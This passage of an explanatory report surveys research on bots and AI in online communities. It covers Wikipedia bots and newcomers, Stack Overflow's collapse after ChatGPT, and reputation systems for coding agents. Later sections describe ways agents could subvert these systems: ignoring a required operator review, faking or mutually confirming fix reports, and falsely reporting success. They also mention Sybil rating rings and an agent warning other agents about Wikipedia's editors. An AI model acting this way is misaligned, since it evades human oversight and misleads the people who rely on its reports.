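Since rejection by software seems to discourage newcomers, other messages from software might encourage them. Zheng and colleagues studied 10,000 people who registered on English Wikipedia and made an edit between March and May 2018. Two months after their first session, 610 were still editing. The researchers recorded who had written to each newcomer and focused on three of their nine bot roles, the ones that most often involve contacting editors.

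Newcomers who heard from an advisor bot, which suggests work or offers a welcome, had 2.4 times the odds of staying. Those who heard from a protector bot, which deals with vandalism and spam, had 0.65 times the odds, and messages from notifier bots made no significant difference. A message from a person went with odds 1.7 times as high. Results for individual bots varied more:

| Bot | What it does | Newcomers contacted | Odds of staying, compared with no contact |
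|---|---|---|---|
| HostBot | Invites newcomers to a help forum | 462 | 2.4 times |
| SuggestBot | Recommends articles to improve | 3 | 8.7 times |
| ClueBot NG | Reverts suspected vandalism | 911 | 0.5 times |
| XLinkBot | Removes unsuitable links | 52 | 2.2 times |
| SineBot | Signs unsigned comments | 15 | No significant difference |

The figure for SuggestBot is weak evidence because it is based on three people. The one for ClueBot NG is hard to interpret because the bot writes mainly to suspected vandals, many of whom would have left anyway. Unlike Halfaker and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues did not separate well-meaning newcomers from the others. They controlled for the number of edits in the first session, but this does not identify vandals, who can also make many edits.

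XLinkBot is the most interesting case because, like ClueBot NG, it undoes people's work, but its messages are longer and friendlier. They give the specific reason for the revert, link to the relevant guideline and explain how the bot works. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this could explain the different results, although someone who adds a poor link may also be more serious about editing than someone who adds an insult. *An Empirical Analysis of Human-Bot Interaction on Reddit* (Ma and Lalor, 2020) provides some independent evidence that tone matters. It studied one bot's comments and found that people replied more positively when the comment was more positive.

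The case for HostBot is stronger because Morgan and Halfaker had already tested its invitations in a controlled experiment, in which newcomers who received one were more likely to stay. The invitation leads to the Teahouse, a forum where experienced editors answer beginners' questions. This introduction to other people may explain why HostBot succeeded and the Reddit bot of Oda and colleagues did not. The Reddit bot's awards, which involved nothing beyond the bot's message, did not make people more active.

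### Who replies to whom on Reddit

Bots can also change how established members treat one another. Safadi, Lalor and Berente's *The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities* analyses almost 70 million Reddit posts and distinguishes two kinds of bot. Members set up reflexive bots, which respond automatically to what people post. The University of Georgia's *More chatter and less connection* gives the example of WikiTextBot, which replied to any post containing a Wikipedia link with a summary of the page. Moderators set up supervisory bots, such as AutoModerator, to help run a community.

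Where reflexive bots were more active, there was less direct reciprocity and more generalised reciprocity. In direct reciprocity, Farid answers Grace's question and Grace later answers one of Farid's. In generalised reciprocity, Farid answers Grace and Grace answers Hana, without either expecting a favour back from the person they helped. WikiTextBot could reduce direct reciprocity by supplying a summary that one member would otherwise have asked another for. The summary may also give other people something to discuss.

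Supervisory bots were associated with weaker preferential attachment, the tendency for people who already get a lot of attention to attract more. Suppose three members have received 80, 15 and 5 replies. If newcomers choose whom to answer in proportion to earlier replies, the most popular member has an 80 per cent chance of getting the next one. With weaker preferential attachment, that chance is lower, and the next reply is more likely to go to one of the other two. Supervisory bots might have this effect by applying the same rules to well-known members as to everyone else, or by removing some of the posts that attract the most attention.

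The University of Notre Dame, where two of the researchers work, describes the overall result as more engagement but a loss of deeper human interaction. That loss is a reasonable worry for a support group, where members benefit from getting to know one another, but less so for a question-and-answer site. Stack Overflow depends on generalised reciprocity, since the people who can answer a question rarely need help from the person who asked it. Very strong direct reciprocity there can even be a sign of a voting ring.

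The study does not establish that bots caused these patterns. A growing community may install more bots and also have more strangers, who are less likely to return each other's replies. With 70 million posts, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, and the published abstract reports only the direction of each effect, not its size.

### Imported maps and a newcomer's first task

A program can also affect people who never come across it, by finishing work before they arrive. OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers draw, added Census Bureau roads to its map of the United States in a one-time bulk import. The software did not stay to take part in the community, but the import resembles the work of Wikipedia's generator bots and provides unusually good evidence about what volunteers do afterwards.

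Mappers had argued for years about such imports, without much proof on either side. In *Scientific paper on "Information Seeding"*, a message to the project's mailing list, Ramm (2017) writes that some believed too many imports hurt the growth of local communities, while others believed an import could "kick-start" one.

*Information Seeding and Knowledge Production in Online Communities* (Nagaraj, 2021) studies the effects of an oversight that gave about 60 per cent of American counties a complete census map and the rest a less complete one. Which counties got which map was close to random, so later differences in what volunteers did probably resulted from the maps. The data covered more than 350 million contributions by more than 577,000 people.

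Volunteers contributed significantly less in the counties that had started with the complete map, and the long-term quality of the map there was also lower. Having fewer roads left to draw can't be the only reason, since the counties that started with the complete map should then have kept their lead in quality. However, importing the complete map helped densely populated cities and did not discourage the most committed mappers.

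Nagaraj attributes the result to a sense of ownership. People who have drawn the basic map of their town feel responsible for it and come back to improve it, but they don't feel that way about a map that came from a government file.

Learning may also play a part. Someone who opens a nearly empty map can see that their own street is missing, draw it in a few minutes because they know where it goes, and learn the editing software by doing so. On a complete map, the remaining jobs are harder to find and need more skill, such as marking illegal turns at a junction or realigning roads that the census placed a few metres off. Experienced mappers can go straight to those jobs, but a beginner who has never drawn a street may not know how to start. This explanation would fit the finding that committed mappers were not put off, though the study did not test it separately from ownership.

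The same concern led Scott Shambaugh to reserve the matplotlib task for beginners. Halfaker and colleagues cite research showing that newcomers to Wikipedia already had trouble finding work to do. Bots that fix the simplest problems make that search harder. SuggestBot is meant to help by recommending specific articles and listing what each one needs.

### Which tasks support people and which replace them

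Bots support people most clearly when the work is urgent or repetitive and teaches a beginner little. Reverting obvious vandalism is the best-supported example, because the ClueBot NG outages show what happened without the bot. Software updates are probably another example, although the GitHub study can't prove that bots made the teams steadier. Bots also support participation by introducing newcomers to experienced members, who then continue the conversation together.

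Bots are more likely to replace people when they respond to newcomers' mistakes or do easy tasks that newcomers could have done. A volunteer who reverts a clumsy edit can explain what was wrong and answer questions about it. The strongest evidence that finished work can discourage later contributors comes from OpenStreetMap, and the exceptions there suggest that the risk is greatest in small local communities whose members are new.

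The same bot can save people time and turn away well-meaning newcomers. ClueBot NG saved 333 hours with its 40,000 monthly reverts, but if 1 per cent of them hit well-meaning newcomers, 400 people a month would receive an automated rejection. Passing doubtful edits to a person would avoid some of this if that person had time to reply. Huggle's users made their own decisions and still answered only 7 per cent of newcomers.

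In communities that award points, easy tasks also give newcomers their first points. A bot that repairs 10,000 broken links on Wikipedia has no use for the credit, but a newcomer who repaired 500 of them would learn how to edit and earn access to more of the site's protected pages.

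## The fall in human questions since AI assistants arrived

An AI assistant can reduce participation in a community even if it has no account there. If a chatbot answers a programmer's question privately, the programmer has no reason to post it, and nobody earns points for answering it. Stack Overflow has the clearest record of this change because anyone can count its questions with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the network's database.

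PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports question counts as of early August 2026. Stack Overflow received 207,204 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and more than two million a year from 2013 to 2017. It received 1,336,266 in 2022, 788,512 in 2023, 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981 in 2025. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives newer counts, from data up to 24 October.

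| Month | Count in early August 2026 | Count in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | – | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | – | 969 |

In March 2014, people asked about as many questions every three and a half hours as they did in all of September 2026. October had 808 questions by the 24th, so it was likely to end near 1,000.

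The counts change partly because moderators and authors keep deleting questions, which the Data Explorer then leaves out. In mid-August, Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) reported a July count of 1,304, which had fallen 19 per cent by late October. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 25,566 for December 2024, while later queries found about 17,900. A recent month still includes questions that will soon be deleted, so comparing it with an old month slightly understates the fall. The counts for December 2025 and June 2026 rose instead, and the cause is unclear. A recent month's count may therefore be off by several hundred, a small error compared with 207,204.

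### Separating AI from the earlier decline

Stack Overflow was already shrinking when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That month it received 109,120 questions, little more than half the peak. Between 2020 and 2022 the annual total fell by about 15 per cent a year. As a rough projection, three more years at that rate would have left about 817,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. This probably overstates the earlier decline, because 2020 was an unusually busy year.

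Researchers made more careful estimates for the first few months. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose members had less use for ChatGPT. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were about mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT did badly at the time. The researchers used difference-in-differences, the method that Borwankar and colleagues applied to Stack Overflow's ban on machine-written answers, and fitted this equation to weekly counts of questions and answers:

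log(posts) = *a*ₚ + *b*ₜ + β × *treated* + error.

Here *a*ₚ is the usual level of site *p*, and *b*ₜ captures anything that affected all five sites in week *t*. The variable *treated* is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how far Stack Overflow departed from the other sites. The estimate of β was −0.163, which means posts were 15 per cent lower on average over the six months, since *e*^−0.163 is 0.85. The gap grew to about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. Questions alone were 10 per cent lower on average, though this result is less certain.

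Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25 per cent a lower bound because some people on the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT too. But the figure could also be too high. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites can't remove the effect of anything that happened only to Stack Overflow. The ban on machine-written answers was one such event.

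Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared Stack Overflow's traffic with that of a weighted mix of popular websites whose combined traffic had closely followed it before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had about a million fewer visitors a day than the mix predicted, a loss of roughly 12 per cent.

Burtch and colleagues compared the change in questions under the 50 most popular subject tags around 30 November 2022 with the change around the same date a year earlier. This comparison removes the effect of a steady decline, but not of an accelerating one. In slides about the study, they put the fall at about 15 per cent. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reports a similar average fall in questions of 14 per cent, reaching 28 per cent by May 2023.

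These estimates cover only the beginning of the fall. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, monthly questions had dropped by 84 per cent. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their comparison because people in Russia and China could by then use other good models, and models had become much better at mathematics. The four sites could no longer be used to estimate what would have happened without AI, so there is no equally careful estimate of the later, much larger losses.

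### Reddit and Wikipedia

Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit communities that discuss the same programming topics as Stack Overflow. They suggest that people go to these communities partly for the company of other programmers, while Stack Overflow concentrates on exchanging information, which a chatbot can replace more easily.

Ibrahim and Zaki extended the comparison beyond programming. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where members mostly share projects and photographs. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby communities, and the data ruled out a relative decline of more than 3.4 per cent.

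Machine-written posts could have hidden a loss of human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore ran a detector on a sample of posts and compared the change in average scores between advice and hobby communities, so that a constant error rate would cancel out. By 2024 and 2025, the share of machine-written posts had risen by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones.

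The researchers also repeated their analysis of post counts at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when its true effect had to be zero. This check helped them interpret the decline in communities that answer questions out of curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive. Posts there fell by 18.3 per cent relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by about 18 per cent a year, so the drop may not be an effect of AI. Stack Overflow's earlier decline was almost as fast, so without a good comparison group, its first few months after the release would be weak evidence that AI caused its losses. Most of those losses came later, however, and Reddit's early resilience does not show that its advice communities will keep their members.

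Wikipedia seems to have lost readers. PPC Land reports that the site's human traffic fell by 8 per cent over a year, although automated crawlers pushed total visits up. Most readers never edit, so fewer visits don't necessarily mean less editing. But new editors usually start as readers, and if the same share of readers took up editing, an 8 per cent fall in readers would mean 8 per cent fewer new editors.

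The evidence on whether Wikipedia editing has already fallen is mixed. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues that found limited effects on contributions. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites other research that reports declining participation.

### Strict moderation as a rival explanation

Many programmers blame Stack Overflow's own culture for its decline. They complain that moderators and experienced members closed questions too quickly, dismissed them as duplicates and treated beginners harshly. PPC Land cites research that found 49 per cent of 968 posts by new users met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. The company admitted in a 2018 blog post that the site wasn't very welcoming, and later added a badge to identify new contributors.

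This explanation fits the slow decline before 2022 better than the collapse that followed. The complaints were already long-standing when the site still received more than 1.3 million questions a year. Moderators did not become several times stricter in December 2022, and many stopped moderating during the 2023 strike.

The pattern across programming languages also suggests that AI was responsible. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity fell more for languages with more public code on GitHub, with a correlation of −0.45. Language models had more examples of those languages to learn from. Strict moderation would explain this pattern only if moderators had become stricter about popular languages at the same time.

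Stack Overflow's treatment of beginners and the arrival of chatbots probably reinforced each other. In 2015, a beginner who disliked the site had few equally good places to ask, so many put up with closed questions or rude comments. Chatbots later gave beginners an alternative. Comparing Stack Overflow with Reddit doesn't show how much each cause mattered, because Reddit's programming communities may have kept their members by being friendlier or by offering something that AI could not.

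The studies also differ on who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of askers' accounts rose after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that newer members were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by people who had never posted before fell by only 8 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts. Both findings could be true if many of those who left had joined recently and posted a few times.

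Other events may have contributed. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns against attributing the whole decline after 2022 to AI, given the strike and later policy changes. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* also mentions protests in 2024 over the company's partnership with OpenAI. It cites the company's layoffs of 28 per cent of its staff as a sign of trouble before AI, but these came in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release.

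A smaller site in the same network, for people who write software for the Ethereum blockchain, provides better evidence of trouble before AI assistants arrived. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that members with at least 10,000 points wrote 53.5 per cent of the site's accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9 per cent in 2022. Many experts had therefore already stopped contributing. The number of questions then fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025.

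### Whether the remaining questions are harder

The fall in questions would matter less if only easy or repetitive ones were disappearing. Knowledge at Wharton describes a working paper by Neha Sharma and Simin Li that analyses about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if nobody had used its combination of tags before. After ChatGPT's release, familiar questions fell by 13.4 per cent, or about 10,669 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9 per cent, or about 1,672 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9 per cent of the total.

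A question with a new combination of tags isn't necessarily difficult, because it could be a simple one about two tools that people rarely use together. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) measures length and difficulty more directly. The average question grew from about 39 lines to 43.5 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers trained a program on coding exercises labelled easy, medium or hard, then used it to classify the site's questions. Medium questions became more common and easy ones less so, but the share of hard questions did not clearly change. They concluded that people still needed answers from other programmers for problems that went beyond the basics.

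Han and colleagues followed the change for three years and found a larger shift. The share of Python questions that an AI classifier rated as basic fell from 33 to about 7 per cent, while the share rated advanced rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The fall in easy questions occurred almost entirely in popular subjects, where Stack Overflow already had plenty of answers that could be used to train a model.

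The number of difficult questions can fall even as their share rises. If the whole site had the same proportions as Python questions, it would have received about 16,700 advanced questions in an average month of 2022 and about 2,000 in December 2025. The increase in novel questions can't have lasted either, because the site received 969 questions in total in September 2026, fewer than the 1,672 extra novel questions a month that Sharma and Li found in 2023.

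The 2025 argument that crowd answers still matter relies on data that end in May 2023, so it describes an early stage. A narrower version still holds, in that some people use crowd answers to check what AI tells them. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64 per cent of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions, but 16 per cent said they visited more often to check the sources of AI answers. Stack Overflow ran the survey itself and probably reached few people who had stopped using the site.

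Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's argument that critics who talk of its death "confuse a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of that knowledge. The existing answers remain useful to people and AI models, but they don't make up for the missing questions about software released after people stopped asking.

### What fewer questions do to reputation

A member who wants points now has far fewer questions to answer. An answer earns 25 points if the asker accepts it and one other person upvotes it. At that rate, a newcomer needs 120 answers to reach 3,000 points, which is enough to vote on closing questions. Doing this within a month would have meant answering about one in every 1,700 questions people posted in March 2014, but one in eight in September 2026. Newcomers will therefore find it hard to replace the experienced members who can close questions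 or edit posts without approval.

People who answer questions on Stack Overflow also earn points when readers upvote their answers. Someone who gets a solution from an AI assistant usually doesn't see the original post and so can't upvote it, which means the author gets no points for any help the answer gave. Stack Overflow acknowledges that AI tools don't always credit the people whose answers they use.

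This loss of recognition may encourage people to stop answering. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced members reduced their answers more than their questions, and suggested that a smaller audience had made answering less rewarding. When fewer people answer, askers may leave too. On the Ethereum site, the median wait for an answer rose from 3.35 hours in 2022 to 12.83 hours in 2025, whereas an assistant replies in seconds.

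With fewer voters, each score also becomes a less reliable guide to quality. Suppose that 70 per cent of all potential voters would upvote an answer and the rest would downvote it. If *n* of them vote at random, the share of upvotes will typically miss the true figure by about

√(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*).

The typical error is about 5 percentage points with 100 votes and about 23 with 4. A good answer with only four votes could easily look mediocre, and the score of an answer with no votes can't be used to judge its quality.

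Early evidence on actual votes is less clear. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted the votes each post received in its first five weeks and found no detectable change after ChatGPT's release. Burtch and colleagues found that answers became more likely to have more downvotes than upvotes, which they attribute to the shrinking number of contributors. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* reports that average question scores roughly halved over two years, with no obvious acceleration after ChatGPT. Older questions had more time to collect votes, so part of that decline may not be real.

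Members' total scores don't fall as the site shrinks. Someone who earned 50,000 points by 2015 keeps them, along with the privileges they bring, even after years without answering. An equally capable programmer who joins in 2026 has little chance of catching up. The totals therefore increasingly reflect when people joined, and become less useful for judging who can answer a question about current software.

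The voting ring of Ana, Ben and Cleo needed 162 questions over 27 days to bring all three members past 3,000 points. That would have been less than 0.1 per cent of the questions asked in March 2014, but about 17 per cent of those asked in September 2026. The ring would be much easier to notice on the smaller site, although fewer experienced members would be around to look.

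## Reputation systems built for AI agents

Stack Overflow launched a beta of Stack Overflow for Agents on 10 June 2026, when people were asking fewer than 2,000 questions a month on its original site. The new site is intended for coding agents, which are AI agents that write and repair programs. They exchange data with its servers instead of browsing web pages.

Stack Overflow built it to stop agents from solving the same problem again and again. An agent may spend 20 minutes working around a change in outside software, then lose the solution when its session ends. Another agent that meets the same problem five minutes later has to start from nothing. The company calls this the "Ephemeral Intelligence Gap" in its launch post.

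### From registration to report

An agent takes part as follows:

1. A person signs in with a Stack Overflow account and registers the agent, which then appears with that person's name.
2. Before starting unfamiliar work, the agent searches the site and uses any fix it finds.
3. If it finds none and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post and shows the draft to its operator.
4. Agents and developers who later try the fix report whether it worked.
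5. The site displays these reports beside the post, along with votes and replies, so that later visitors can judge whether the fix suits their own case.

At launch there were three types of post. A Question describes an unsolved problem and what the agent has already tried. A TIL, short for "today I learned", records a fix, the failed attempts before it and the underlying cause. A Blueprint describes a design that works for many similar systems. Blueprints have to meet the highest standard, because a bad one could mislead every agent that builds that kind of system.

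Agents use TILs and Blueprints more than questions and answers, according to the notes for *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, a PHP Architect podcast episode of 2 December 2026. This is unsurprising, since an agent in the middle of a task can rarely wait for a reply. In Techstrong TV's *Verified Knowledge for AI Coding Agents*, a guest from the company made a similar point about people, saying it was unrealistic to expect them to ask by hand and wait a few days.

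It is unclear how strictly the site enforces human review. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that a person must approve each post and that agents cannot publish directly. The launch post describes a weaker check, an instruction file that tells the agent to show its draft to its operator. The agent can ignore that instruction, either on its own or because its operator told it to. Even a compulsory approval button would not prove that anyone had read the draft.

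Registration is a firmer safeguard because it ties each agent here to a named account from the start, whereas Wikipedia's editors had to work out who was behind TomWikiAssist. The company says an agent's accuracy affects its owner's "established human reputation", but this deters only owners who have a reputation to lose. JonnyFive, the agent pictured in the launch post, belongs to an account with 101 points, which is fewer than each member of the three-person voting ring described earlier had after one round.

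### Rewarding verification

The blog post *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* describes a site that, unlike the original Stack Overflow, awards reputation for verification rather than creation. An agent can report that a fix worked as written, worked with changes or did not work, and these reports count for more than votes.

The rule removes the incentive behind the flood of ChatGPT answers in 2022. Under it, the 60 pasted answers that earned 180 points in the earlier example would earn nothing by themselves.

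However, a report is even easier to fake than an answer, because it only has to name one of three outcomes. An agent could report that 60 fixes worked without running any of them. Several agents could also confirm one another's posts, as a voting ring does with upvotes. If the site could watch the code run, a ring would have to do real work, but the site has only the agents' accounts.

Honest agents can be wrong too. The same blog post notes that agents sometimes imagine they have succeeded, while an AI company running its own coding tool can see whether a program passes its tests. Suppose that 70 per cent of posted fixes work. Agents that try a working fix report success 95 per cent of the time, and agents that try a broken one wrongly report success 20 per cent of the time. After one favourable report, the probability that the fix works is

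(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92.

Suppose the code in a post has a 0.70 probability of being correct, and a favourable report from one agent that ran it raises this to 0.92. Three favourable reports raise it above 0.99 if the agents ran the code and make their mistakes independently. If all three run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 0.92. If none of them ran the code, it stays at 0.70. The post would show three confirmations in every case.

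### A hostile welcome

Members of Stack Overflow's discussion forum disliked the new site. According to the blog post, the announcement there had a score of −48 and all twelve replies were critical. In the most popular reply, with 70 upvotes, a member asked how the company would make money from visitors that don't look at advertisements. In the next reply, a member pointed out that Stack Overflow's terms of service banned AI agents from using the platform. Others objected that the new site's content lacked the open licence that had let anyone reuse the original answers, and several members could not tell from the announcement what the product did.

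These complaints reflect distrust that had built up through the moderators' strike and the company's deal with OpenAI, and few of them concern the reputation rule. The blogger, who uses coding agents every day, thought the problem was real and the design better than its reception suggested, but doubted that Stack Overflow was the right company to solve it.

Figures on usage are scarce. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that people eventually created agents at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a ChatGPT plugin. Without a starting figure, this doesn't show how many agents were created, and it doesn't measure posts or reports. The company still described the site as a beta at the end of October, in a statement quoted by Slashdot.

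### Mozilla.ai's cq

Before Stack Overflow tried this, the AI researcher Andrew Ng had asked in the letter *Let’s Help Agents Share Their Work* whether coding agents should have a Stack Overflow of their own. Mozilla.ai, an AI company set up by Mozilla, had begun building one in early March 2026.

Its blog post *cq* describes a shared store of short lessons. Before connecting a program to the payment company Stripe, for example, an agent might learn from the store that Stripe returns a success code even when it refuses a request for arriving too soon after others. An agent that discovers something new can propose it, and other agents can confirm that it works or mark it as out of date.

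The confirmations attach to the lesson, not to the agent that wrote it, so an agent has no personal score to build up and one less reason to cheat. Someone could still want a particular lesson to succeed. For example, a software company might have ten of its own agents confirm that its product is the best solution to a common problem.

Mozilla.ai plans to give more weight to lessons that several agents have confirmed in different projects, but so far it describes its reputation and trust signals as ideas. The working prototype includes a store on the user's own machine, a way to share lessons within an organisation and a screen where people can review them. InfoQ reports that the project also envisages a public "Global Commons". A public store would need a way to check that ten confirmations came from ten different projects, because its users, unlike colleagues who share a private store,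 may not be able to ask one another about a doubtful lesson.

### Karma on Moltbook

Moltbook has no such practical purpose. It is the social network where TomWikiAssist warned other agents about Wikipedia's editors. It opened on 27 January 2026 with communities, votes, followers and karma modelled on Reddit's. Meta acquired it in March. By the end of March, Moltbook reported about 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026).

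*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that one account wrote 6,384 posts in 15 days, an average of about one every three and a half minutes. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) examined about half of all posts from the first 12 days and found that 32.9 per cent, or roughly 122,000, were duplicates with the same title and text. Because this figure counts posts, it doesn't measure how many accounts were copies of one another.

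*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and number of followers, and concluded that karma is a robust indicator of trust among agents, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. A correlation of 0.43 means that karma accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in follower counts (0.43² ≈ 0.18), and an agent could gain both just by being seen by many others. On aNobii, the empty account lajello became popular just by visiting people's profiles. Moltbook's votes also aren't based on how well an agent completed a task, so high karma is weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

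It is also uncertain whose popularity is measured by karma. *Behind the Prompt* treats every poster as an AI agent, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* notes that Moltbook neither excludes people nor verifies that its agents are real. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that people may imitate them. Such imitation would reverse the situation on Reddit, where the Zurich accounts had to pass as people.

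*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to distinguish accounts directed by people from those running on their own by the timing of their posts. Software on a schedule posts at regular intervals, while a person posts in bursts. The study measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give a score of 0, and gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give about 1.1. By this measure, 36.9 per cent of authors posted irregularly enough to suggest that a person was directing them.

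A security breach forced Moltbook offline on 31 January, and operators had to log their agents in again afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, as one would expect if people were running them by hand and noticed at once that the site was back.

Timing is still a poor way to judge how much a person controls any single account. A script with random delays, like the one that posted the Zurich comments, would look human, and software that posts on the hour could be publishing text that a person dictated word for word. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that even automated agents follow files in which their operators specify their beliefs, personality and posting rules. It also found that people had bypassed Moltbook's checks on agents to run large spam campaigns.

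The posts that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, came overwhelmingly from agents that showed strong signs of direct human prompting, according to *The Moltbook Illusion*. Accounts that seemed to run automatically almost never returned a comment from another agent, at a rate 23 times lower than in human social networks.

### ERC-8004 and its public ratings

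ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agents that do business with strangers. For instance, one agent might hire another to translate a document without knowing how well the other agent translates. The standard keeps its records on blockchains.

It defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number linked to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry holds ratings, each with a score and optional labels such as "uptime". The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as having someone else repeat the job.

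The rules on who may rate an agent have become looser. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed that an agent and its client, also an agent, should both register, and that the agent should authorise the client to give feedback when it accepts a task. A later draft published by Ethereum let unregistered clients rate an agent but still required the agent's signed permission. In the version now running, anyone with a wallet (a blockchain account) can submit a rating, except the agent's owner and approved operators (Quicknode, 2026).

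An agent that controls who may rate it can refuse permission to likely critics and grant it to friends. If raters don't need permission, a stranger who has never used the agent can praise it or ruin its score. The ban on rating one's own agent does little, because an owner can open a second wallet. According to the later draft, even signed permission would only partly reduce spam, and Sybil accounts could still inflate the scores of fake agents.

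In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
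| Reviewers flagged as Sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose scores they affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents seemed able to do any work. Many of the others were placeholders created in bulk, and on Ethereum the top 1 per cent of wallets owned 58.5 per cent of agents. Counts of new agents, like the one EconoTimes reports for Stack Overflow's site, may therefore be a poor measure of activity.

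The Sybil figures are less certain than the registrations. *AgentValve* (2026) looks for reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source, and calls the resulting groups "candidate" campaigns. A shared source doesn't prove a Sybil campaign, since a platform might legitimately fund the wallets of many unrelated users. On Ethereum, the flagged reviewers concentrated on about a quarter of rated agents, so most scores there did not depend on them.

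The scores have more basic problems, regardless of which accounts are Sybils. More than 98 per cent of ratings included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, so nothing in the record showed that the reviewer had used the agent. The ratings also measure different things. If one client rates an agent 5 out of 5 and another records 99 per cent uptime, the average of 52 is meaningless.

A single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above 90, a plausible threshold for trusting it. An average is easy to move when there are few ratings. An agent with one rating of 85 rises to an average of 92.5 after a rating of 100. With ten ratings averaging 85, it would need six ratings of 100 to pass 90. At the prices in the table, those six would cost about 33 cents on Ethereum and less than 2 cents on Base.

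Requiring proof of payment would make false ratings more expensive, but an owner could pay their own agent from a second wallet and get most of the money back. Signed receipts in file-sharing networks have the same weakness, because two colluding members can issue them to each other. *AgentValve* describes a risk that arises when an agent uses such a score to decide how much to pay. A rating that costs a fraction of a cent could then put any amount of money at risk, because the reputation registry does not limit how much a buyer stakes on a score.

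An agent's owner can also sell its identity, because its number is a token, and the ratings stay with that number. A buyer could acquire a good record without having done the work behind it. Conversely, an honest owner may be unable to carry a record from one place to another. The forum post *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes its author's agent, which runs on three blockchains and has three numbers and three scores, with nothing on the record to connect them.

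### What an outsider can confirm

| | Who answers for an agent | What earns standing | What an outsider can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow for Agents | The person whose account registered it | Reports on whether fixes worked | Which account owns the agent |
| cq | The team that runs a private store; unsettled for a public one | Confirmations, which go to the lesson | Whether a lesson works, if a person reviews it |
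| Moltbook | Its operator, whom other members may be unable to identify | Votes | How many votes an agent has |
| ERC-8004 | The owner of a wallet, who may be anonymous | Ratings from almost any other wallet | Which wallet gave each rating, and when |

Stack Overflow's approach is the most useful when something goes wrong, because moderators know whose account to act against. A blockchain preserves the evidence better. Under ERC-8004, a reviewer can mark a rating as withdrawn but can't delete it, so anyone can later examine a suspicious burst of praise, though the record doesn't establish whether the ratings were accurate.

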